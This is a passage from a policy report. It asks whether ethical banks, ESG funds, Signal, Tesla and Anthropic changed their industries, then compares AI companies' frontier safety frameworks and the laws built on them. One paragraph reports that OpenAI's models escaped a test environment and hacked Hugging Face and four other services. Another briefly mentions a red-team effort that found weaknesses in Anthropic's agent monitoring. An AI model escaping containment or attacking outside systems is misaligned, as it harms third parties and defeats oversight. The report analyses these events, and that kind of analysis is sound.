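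The other regions had received a price cut too, though a smaller one, so the trial would miss any response that was the same across Mexico. It also measured the effect of a price cut by a profit-making bank, not the arrival of an ethical one. Even so, rivals were ignoring an offer that cost Compartamos little. The working paper found no change in the bank's profits. The published version, Karlan and Zinman (2020), also titled *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit*, found that they rose from the second year, though the estimate is imprecise. Showing that a practice is affordable does little to spread it if competitors have no reason to pay attention.

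### Ethical banks

Triodos Bank opened in the Netherlands in 1980 to finance organisations that benefit people, the environment or culture, and it publishes the names of those it lends to. Its peers include GLS Bank in Germany. Triodos's balance sheet has grown to about €17 billion, but that of ING, the largest Dutch bank, is about €1 trillion. A business that Triodos refuses can usually borrow elsewhere, so refusing a loan keeps Triodos from funding a project but doesn't necessarily stop it. Triodos probably makes more difference when it lends to a wind farm or organic farm that other banks consider too small or unfamiliar.

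Growth has strained Triodos's relations with its investors. The bank avoided the stock market for decades and raised capital by selling certificates, mostly to its customers, at a price it calculated itself. In early 2021 it suspended this trade because too many holders wanted to sell. The certificates were worth far less when trading resumed on an outside platform in 2023, and the bank listed them on the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2025. Its investors now have a daily market price to compare with the bank's social aims, as investors in Etsy and Allbirds did.

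The Co-operative Bank in Britain, a much older bank, adopted an ethical policy in 1992 after asking its customers what they wanted. It promised, among other things, not to finance arms sales to oppressive governments. In 2013 the bank turned out to be £1.5 billion short of capital, largely because of bad property loans it had taken on when it merged with the Britannia Building Society in 2009. The ethical policy neither caused these losses nor made the bank prudent.

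The rescue gave most of the bank to its bondholders, including American hedge funds. The bank kept its ethical policy despite the risk of mission drift. It wrote the policy into its articles of association and widened it in 2015 after consulting customers again. The new owners had a commercial reason to keep the policy, because it was one of the few things that distinguished a damaged bank from its larger rivals. In January 2025 the Coventry Building Society, which is owned by its customers, bought the bank.

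There is little evidence that any large bank changed its lending because of Triodos or the Co-operative Bank. Credit unions did lead small American banks to offer better rates, but savers notice rates, while few customers know which companies their bank lends to. In 2003, ten large banks adopted the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social rules for financing big projects, after pressure from campaigners, who had targeted Citigroup in particular. Starbucks agreed to buy fair trade coffee under similar pressure.

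### Responsible investment

Religious investors were avoiding shares in alcohol, tobacco and weapons companies long before responsible investment became an industry. Two Methodists started the Pax World Fund in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for Americans who did not want to profit from arms. In 2006 a group of large investors launched the Principles for Responsible Investment with the support of the United Nations, and more than 5,000 organizations eventually signed them. Most responsible investment funds now use the label ESG, for environmental, social and governance.

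An ESG label is easy to adopt, so the test of an ESG fund is whether it holds different companies from other funds. *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) compared American ESG funds with other funds run by the same firms between 2010 and 2018. The companies in the ESG funds had worse records of compliance with labour and environmental law. They were more likely to disclose their carbon emissions, but also emitted more per dollar of revenue. The ratings that many funds rely on were higher for companies that disclosed more, but not for those that complied better with the law.

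This is symbolic imitation as defined in this report. A fund could hold badly behaved companies to improve them, but it would need to show how it voted its shares. The ESG funds also charged higher fees.

Even a fund that strictly avoids bad companies may not affect them. Some of the money a shopper spends on fair trade coffee reaches a farmer, but when a fund sells shares in an oil company, another investor buys them and the company neither gains nor loses cash. The sale hurts the company only if it lowers the share price enough to make raising money more expensive.

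Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how much ethical investors raise a company's cost of capital by avoiding its shares. The effect depends on how much of the market's money belongs to ethical investors, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares resemble the rest. At recent levels of ethical investment, they found the effect too small to change what companies build, because other investors need only a slightly better return to hold the unwanted shares. They also could not detect any change in the cost of capital of companies that had joined or left an ESG index.

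If avoiding polluting companies' shares did raise their financing costs, it might increase pollution. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), Hartzmark and Shue found that heavily polluting companies pollute more when their financing costs rise, probably because companies short of money put off buying cleaner equipment. Clean companies hardly improve when their financing costs fall, and they have few emissions to cut. If a cement maker emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon per million dollars of revenue and an insurer emits 5, a 1% improvement at the cement maker saves 10 tonnes per million dollars, twice what the insurer could save by eliminating its emissions.

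Both papers suggest keeping the shares and voting them. The study of close shareholder votes discussed with B Corps supports this, since competitors copied the companies whose shareholders had voted for change. Investors who care about more than profit have also helped public benefit corporations raise venture capital. That money goes to the company itself, whereas money spent on shares bought from another investor goes to the seller.

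### The retreat

Ethical investment faced growing political opposition in the United States from about 2022. Oil companies' profits rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, so funds that had avoided those companies lagged other funds. Republican state officials also accused financial firms of boycotting the energy industry. Vanguard, one of the world's largest fund managers, left a climate alliance of asset managers in December 2022. BlackRock, the largest, left in January 2025.

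The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had the most ambitious aim. From 2021 its members, eventually more than 140 banks, promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. If this had worked, large incumbents would have adopted the restraint that Triodos had practised alone. In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) used European lending records to test the effect of banks' climate commitments. Banks that had made them did not cut lending to the high-emission sectors they had singled out any more than other banks did, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets.

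Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, and the other five of the six largest American banks followed within about a month. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to aim to limit warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway, and in October the members voted to close the alliance.

Fair trade certifiers also loosened their rules to keep large companies, but their label survived because shoppers recognised it and some companies earned money from it. Hardly anyone chose a bank because it belonged to the alliance, so banks lost little by leaving. Several of the banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets, but Wells Fargo dropped its target for financed emissions in February 2025.

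## The argument that a safety-focused AI lab must be at the frontier

Ethical banks have stayed small, and the largest banks have mostly ignored them. Anthropic's leaders think a safety-focused AI developer has more influence when it leads the field. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It now competes with OpenAI and Google to build the most capable models, and it listed its shares in November 2026.

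### The argument in Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the research case for building such models. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, makes the case about influence in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Together with Claude's constitution, these documents contain an argument with five premises:

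1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. Important safety research needs the most capable models.
3. Other developers and governments listen more to a company with leading products.
4. Commercial success pays for the research and the influence.
5. The company will keep its values while it competes.

Anthropic states the first four fairly openly. It mostly takes the fifth for granted, though Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Askell and colleagues call the strategy a "calculated bet" and accept that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

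Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competition pushes each developer to match the safest one. He expects other companies to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes and to copy practices that attract talented staff. He also expects published analyses of risk to help society oversee the industry. He writes that "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

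### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. This claim is a form of the replacement excuse, but it may be true.

The premise that rapid AI progress will happen regardless was less clearly true when Anthropic's founders began this work. According to Anthropic, members of its founding team developed the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data. The same team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They therefore did much to cause the rapid progress they now treat as a fact to plan around. The journalist Karen Hao found that Google and the large Chinese companies did not spend comparable sums on such models until ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. Google had invented the underlying design,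 so someone would probably have built large language models eventually, but perhaps years later.

By 2026 several companies had the money and knowledge to keep developing frontier AI, and they would hardly stop if any one of them left. They might still all agree to stop together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange about this at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was willing to support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

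If both men meant what they said, each company continues partly because the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country or company that races to build AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) makes its rivals more likely to race. By this argument, a developer that competes because it believes powerful AI is coming anyway helps to bring it about.

### What another competitor does to a race

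A lab that enters the race to make it safer also adds a competitor. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built the best-known model of what this does, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is

score = c − s.

The team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. It avoids disaster with probability s, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team with e = 0 is just as happy if a rival builds safe AI as if it had built it itself, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

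Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and a rival trails the leader by a gap of d. If the leader wins with safety s, the rival's payoff is (1 − e)s. The rival can win instead by setting its own safety just below s − d, which is then its payoff. It leaves the leader alone only if (1 − e)s is at least s − d, or

s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore be only as safe as its lead allows. In the table, the leading company starts 0.6 ahead of its nearest rival, and every company except the new lab has e = 1.

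| Situation | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No new lab | 0.6 | 40% |
| New lab 0.2 behind the leader, with e = 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| New lab 0.2 behind the leader, with e = 0.25 | 0.6 | 40% |
| New lab 0.2 ahead of the old leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| New lab 0.9 ahead of the old leader | 0.9 | 10% |

A new lab close behind the leader doubles the danger if it badly wants to win. The winner also finishes sooner, because it trades safety for speed. The new lab does no harm if it would be nearly as happy for another lab to build safe AI. But a lab that joins the race because it trusts itself more than its rivals probably has a fairly strong preference for beating them, at least the ones it trusts least.

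If the new lab takes a narrow lead, the danger also doubles, however good its intentions, because the old leader is right behind it. Only a wide lead makes the race much safer. This supports the argument for being at the frontier only if the lab gets far ahead of OpenAI and Google, rather than just keeping up with them.

The model leaves out the main benefit that Anthropic claims, which is that safety research lets every company be safer with less delay. If each unit of safety slows a team by k instead of 1, the leader's limit becomes d/(ke). In the second row of the table, the new lab's research would have to cut this slowdown by two-thirds for every company just to bring the risk back to 40%. These numbers are invented, but a safety-focused competitor does have to offset the pressure it adds before it reduces the overall risk.

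In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. In the newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms keep advancing and can stop at any time. If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2% while its rival made no progress, the firm is willing to stop once the risk of disaster in that month reaches 2%. A firm with no rival stops at the same point or earlier, because a rival's progress can only increase the proportional gain from advancing.

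When a firm has a rival, its decision to stop also depends on trust. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop in time. If each thinks the other may be a firm that never stops, they can race until disaster is certain. A safety-focused lab could help by being a competitor that others trust to stop. It would have to be at the frontier, because in this model the risk depends only on the most advanced firm.

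### Research on the most capable models

Anthropic gives four reasons why safety research needs large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems with near-human abilities. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to learn how each method changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to convince anyone of the danger. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, also says that safety work depends heavily on access to frontier technology.

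Anthropic believes that paying to use another company's model is not enough. Customers can send it questions, but they usually cannot examine its inner workings or retrain it as they like.

The same document describes research that does not need a frontier model. Anthropic planned to study deception by deliberately training it into models too small to be dangerous. Outsiders can also study the inner workings of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and try out training methods on them, though these models are somewhat behind the best.

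In September 2026, Amodei wrote that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were so weak that slowing down to address their alignment risks felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he was right, being at the frontier in 2023 taught a lab little about those risks. Anthropic could answer that a lab can't wait until the research becomes valuable to join the frontier, since it needs staff, chips and customers years earlier. But then it must add pressure to the race for years before most of the research benefit arrives.

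Outsiders may also get closer to the best models than Anthropic assumed in 2023. In the same essay, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, including to its training processes. The evaluators had started work by November. If every leading developer did this, people who don't build models could study the best ones in depth. But the access would be voluntary, so a company that disliked the evaluators' findings could end it. The evaluators' job is also to check how a company trains its models rather than to invent better methods. Anthropic's research argument is therefore stronger for developing new training methods than for testing finished models.

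### Paying for it

Safety research at the frontier costs more than any charity could raise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's share prospectus. By his count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, covering those commitments would take nearly 12 years of revenue, so the company has to keep growing fast.

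A company in that position has less freedom to hold back. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A month before the filing, Amodei had written that this process, recursive self-improvement, must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". In November he called for legal speed limits to prevent it from running its full course. The plan and the warnings are compatible if a law binds every developer. Without such a law, the plan as Mowshowitz reads it commits Anthropic to the process its chief executive warns against.

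### Whether the company's values will last

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes unusual protections for the company's mission. Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

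Etsy's board changed course under pressure from activist investors. Anthropic's structure should make it much harder for investors to force such a change, but it offers less protection if the founders themselves change their minds. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree, and he thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

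Legal experts also disagree that the corporate form settles much. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), they said Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, said the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, which is some evidence that it meant what it said about safety. But the delay did not lead OpenAI to wait, and Anthropic has since revised several of its safety commitments.

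### Whether rivals listen to the leader

Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

This fits the evidence that employers respond to a competitor when their staff are hard to replace, as hospitals did with nurses' pay. Leading AI researchers are probably harder to replace than nurses. But Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, and a rival that becomes interested in a practice may adopt only the wording. He also says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. A lab can recruit this way without having the single best model, as long as good researchers want to work there.

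A safety-focused lab could also make its rivals less careful by overtaking them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, riskier development, without knowing when the race would end. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about how companies behave.

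Rivals do at least pay attention when the leader calls for restraint. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Karpf, who opposes letting the industry regulate itself, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed to slow down. A slower race may suit whoever is ahead, so the lead that makes others listen to a company also gives them a reason to distrust its advice. Rivals can also approve of restraint without giving anything up until they have to delay a model.

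Even a successful race to the top may not influence the least careful developer, which is also the least likely to care what job candidates think of its safety practices. Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 17%. If the four careful developers halve their risks and the fifth changes nothing, the total falls only to 13.5%. Halving the fifth developer's risk alone would lower it to 12.4%.

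Amodei does not claim that setting an example is enough. Anthropic acted alone on only the first of the three steps he proposed in September, and he asked governments to require other companies to take the same step. He reports that a White House agreement on AI later recommended similar steps across the industry, though this does not show that officials acted because Anthropic had.

### Signal and WhatsApp

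A very small organisation changed how some of the world's largest companies encrypt messages. The encrypted messaging app Signal belongs to an American nonprofit. The nonprofit's predecessor, a grant-funded project called Open Whisper Systems, wrote a protocol that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. WhatsApp, which Facebook had just bought, began using the protocol in 2014. By April 2016 the protocol covered every message and call among WhatsApp's more than a billion users. Facebook Messenger and Google's messaging app later adopted it.

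This was substantive imitation on an enormous scale, and it did not depend on market share. Open Whisper Systems was a tiny competitor in messaging, but it led in encryption. It gave away its very good method and helped WhatsApp's engineers install it.

WhatsApp also had its own reasons to encrypt messages. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had made privacy a selling point in 2013, and Apple had encrypted iMessage since 2011. WhatsApp's founders cared about privacy, and one of them, Brian Acton, later gave $50 million to set up the foundation behind Signal. WhatsApp would quite possibly have encrypted its messages anyway, though perhaps later or with a weaker design.

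Encryption also cost WhatsApp little, because it did not make money from reading messages. Signal also keeps almost no record of who contacts whom. WhatsApp did not copy that practice, and such records are more useful to an owner that sells advertising. Starbucks also adopted fair trade selectively.

A safety technique that is easy to adopt and works in anyone's model could spread from a small AI organisation in the same way, but probably not if it makes models slower or less useful. The comparison also depends on Anthropic's point that some AI safety methods may be impossible to develop without a very large model, whereas a cryptographer can design a protocol on an ordinary computer.

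### Tesla and other carmakers

Tesla fits the frontier claim better, since it set out to speed the move to sustainable energy and led the market for electric cars for about a decade. Yet some of its influence came before it had sold many cars. Bob Lutz, then vice-chairman of General Motors, said Tesla's plans helped him argue inside the company for an electric model, which became the Chevrolet Volt. If a start-up thought it could build such a car, his engineers could no longer call it impossible.

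In 2023 Ford and General Motors agreed to adopt Tesla's charging connector so that their customers could use its large network of chargers. A small company with an equally good connector would have had much less to offer them.

Meanwhile, governments were also pushing carmakers toward electric cars. California requires them to sell zero-emission cars or buy credits from companies that do. Tesla earned about $1.6 billion from such credits in 2020, more than twice its profit for the year, so its rivals helped fund its lead. The European Union tightened its emissions limits at about the same time, and the electric share of new cars there rose from about 2% in 2019 to 9% in 2021. Companies other than Tesla sold most of the additional electric cars. Fiat Chrysler at first chose to pay Tesla for the right to count Tesla's cars with its own when meeting the limits.

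The United States ended its $7,500 tax credit for electric cars in September 2025. Within a few months, Ford and General Motors had each written off billions of dollars of investment in electric vehicles, even though Tesla was still competing with them. Tesla showed that people would want an electric car, and it probably brought the shift to electric cars forward by some years. But government policy strongly affected how many electric cars its rivals built and whether they kept building them.

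### METR and the first safety frameworks

The frontier safety framework, the idea that leading AI companies have copied most visibly, came from an organisation that builds no frontier models. In such a framework, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its own review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first framework that September, and eleven other companies had followed by December 2025.

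METR did not need a leading product to come up with this, but it did need access to other companies' models. Earlier in 2023, before it took its present name, it had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude with the companies' permission. It also needed one developer to adopt a policy first, because companies could easily have dismissed as impractical a policy that only outsiders had recommended. Once a competitor had adopted one and kept selling its products, that objection was weaker, and other companies had a text to work from.

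The idea might still have spread without Anthropic. METR already worked with OpenAI, which could have gone first. The British government was also asking leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. Without a willing lab in September 2023, frameworks would probably have come later and perhaps required less, but they would very likely still have come.

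Anthropic's most cited success in changing industry practice came when it was a respected developer slightly behind OpenAI. GPT-4 was generally considered the best model at the time, and OpenAI had far more users.

### Three meanings of "frontier"

People who say that a lab must be at the frontier may mean that it needs the best model, a large share of the market, or access to the best models, including those that others build. Which of these a lab needs depends on the kind of influence it wants to have.

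| Kind of influence | What the lab or organisation needs |
|---|---|
| Testing the newest models for danger | Deep access to them, even as an outsider |
| Inventing safer ways to train large models | Its own model, close to the best |
| Proposing a standard | Expertise, some access and a respected first adopter |
| Showing that a safe practice is affordable | A product that sells against the leaders' |
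| Attracting staff whom rivals want | Good pay, enough computing power and a reputation for responsibility |
| Taking customers from careless rivals | A large market share, or a real prospect of one |
| Slowing the whole field alone | The best model by a wide margin |

Most of these require a lab to be near the frontier, but two are open to organisations with no model. Market share matters most where customers can see the difference. A business may switch to a more reliable model if it notices that its current one invents facts or deletes files. It is much less likely to notice how well the developer tested whether the model would help with biological weapons.

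Anthropic may once have aimed for the position just behind the leader. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the company's 2023 document, a commenter said an employee had told them that the company wanted to stay near the front so that its research was relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. This account is second-hand, but the position it describes is close to the one recommended in the table for research and standards.

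A lab in that position gives up the ability to slow the field on its own. Even the leader has only a limited ability to do this, because a company four months ahead can wait about four months before a rival catches up, and it usually has to move fast to build such a lead. Anthropic does not plan to rely on slowing the field alone either. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, the whole industry must slow down together.

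## Whether other AI companies copied the safety-focused labs

A company can publish a frontier safety framework without changing how it builds AI. Other AI companies may have copied Anthropic's framework as selectively as Starbucks copied fair trade, so it matters which terms they adopted and whether they kept to them when doing so became expensive.

### Who published a framework, and when

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

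| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its own |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its own, and sixteen companies at the Seoul summit promise to have one |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish their first frameworks |
| December 2025 | Twelve companies have a framework |

The deadline for the Seoul promise was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta could have copied Anthropic at any time in the previous 17 months, but it published its framework only in the month of the deadline, as did Microsoft and Amazon. The governments behind the summits therefore probably influenced these three companies more than Anthropic's example did. But of the twenty companies that eventually made the promise, eight had still not published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common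 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of the frameworks.

OpenAI moved much faster. On 26 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI (2023) described the framework it was developing in an update for the British government's AI safety summit. But it presented the work as progress on voluntary commitments it had made in July, before Anthropic's policy came out. The two companies also drew on the same small group of people, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI.

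Anthropic probably had more influence on what the frameworks looked like than on whether companies published them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

### What rivals copied

Most frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. METR checked the twelve frameworks for these thresholds and eight other elements. The table shows how many of the eleven companies other than Anthropic included each element.

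| Element | Companies, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a released model | 11 |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 11 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 11 |
| Security against theft of the model | 10 |
| Capability thresholds | 8 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 |
| A schedule for testing | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 6 |

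Every company adopted the elements that restricted it least. Fewer made promises that could require them to stop work, or promised to test thoroughly enough to find out whether they should stop.

The companies' frameworks also differed a good deal. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, included all nine elements. Amazon lacked only the conditions for halting development. Elon Musk's xAI lacked those too, along with a testing schedule and a promise to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. The Canadian company Cohere had four of the nine, and its framework deals mainly with harms such as malware and discrimination, not catastrophes. Cohere's models are less capable than the leaders', so it may have had less to guard against, but its case shows that a company could leave out most of the elements and still count as having a framework.

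Some of OpenAI's wording is close to Anthropic's. Anthropic set a threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI set one for models that give novices with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Both companies promised stronger safeguards before releasing such a model. xAI committed to less, describing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

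Even a detailed framework can let a company decide whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework says safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls "super vague".

Outside review is harder to compare, because METR counted a company's intention to set up oversight, including oversight by its own board. METR has done some outside checking itself, working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

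Independent graders have ranked Anthropic first or joint first, but with poor marks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety overall, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. In December it raised OpenAI to a C+. Late that year the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them between 8% and 35%. It calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices already in use among the twelve. In a full race to the top, the companies would already have copied these practices from one another.

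### What OpenAI did when its framework applied

The best evidence of substantive imitation comes from August 2026, when OpenAI stopped some of its training. Its framework requires strong safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" capability. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached this level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI also required closer monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored. A company that had copied only the wording of Anthropic's framework would not have accepted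 these delays and this expense.

OpenAI had another reason to stop. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". However, by its own account, OpenAI halted some of its models' work immediately after the incident, before it made the finding about Astra. The framework's rule on Critical models therefore cannot have caused the first part of the halt.

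The framework probably still affected what happened next. It gave OpenAI's safety staff a published commitment to cite, and it applied to Astra even though, according to OpenAI, the model was not involved in the hack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the stronger safeguards required for release, and the model went on sale that month.

OpenAI carried out a kind of promise that Anthropic had introduced. By then, a February 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy had removed the company's own commitment to pause.

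### Looser terms spread too

Several companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weak. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), another GovAI study, found such terms, explicit or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025.

| Date | Company | Term |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | May loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting government |
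| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption of its measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| February 2025 | Meta | A model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack |
| February 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon | Risk is what a model adds to tools already available |
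| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without them |

Meta's condition that a model be the unique cause of an attack may matter most, though it looks the mildest. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. But if a competitor's model could already help with the same attack, Meta's would not be the unique cause and might never reach the threshold.

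OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that one company's strict safeguards achieve little when people can get the same help elsewhere. This is the replacement excuse again, and it is true for some dangers, since a person who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model gives it. Williams and colleagues point out that the argument fails for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a poorly guarded model gives one user in a million dangerous medical advice. A company with 10 million users would then harm 10 people. If a company with a billion users lowered its safeguards to match, it would harm another 1,000.

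A company also has to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well the competitor protects it, which outsiders can rarely find out. Standards could weaken gradually even if these comparisons were accurate. If six companies in turn each accept 5% more risk than the last, the sixth accepts 34% more than the original level. OpenAI's version limits this somewhat, because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to and to announce any change.

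The dates are consistent with other companies having copied the term from Anthropic, and OpenAI's wording is close enough to Anthropic's that it plausibly did so. But several companies could have reached the same idea separately, because safeguards were becoming more expensive for all of them and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and very capable model in January 2025. A company can also reverse a loosening, as Google DeepMind did in September 2025 when it removed its broadest sentence but kept a narrower one about security.

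### After Anthropic's 2026 revision

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy these reports, but worried that some would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

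OpenAI did not use it that way in the months that followed. The company paused training in August and said it would extend its framework. But OpenAI is only one company and had just had a serious incident, so its conduct is weak evidence of how Google, Meta or xAI responded.

OpenAI has not copied the Risk Reports exactly either, but it has begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. 李 reports in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 14 September that the company now prepared one before any large training run likely to make a model much more capable, and that other labs should do the same. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines.

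A safety case written before training could prevent more harm than a report on models already in use, but it would inform the public less unless OpenAI published it. Anthropic's reports are not an obvious source of the idea, because OpenAI took it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Google DeepMind already required a safety case before releasing its riskiest models.

In its revision, Anthropic promises in turn to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own, provided it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top. But the cost condition excuses Anthropic from the expensive safeguards, which are also the ones competition is least likely to spread.

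AI companies may soon write a standard together. 李 cites a report in The Information that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body in September. OpenAI said that month that it would pursue voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for those standards. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance also began with broad support from its industry's largest firms, but those firms left when membership became inconvenient.

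### From company policy to law

Legislators have turned some of these voluntary promises into legal requirements. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI rules. California and New York adopted their laws in 2025. The same year, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to show developers of general-purpose AI how to comply with its binding AI Act.

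| | What it requires | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report regularly on catastrophic risks | Where to set thresholds and which safeguards to use |
| RAISE Act | Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Much the same |
| EU code | Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached | How much risk is acceptable |

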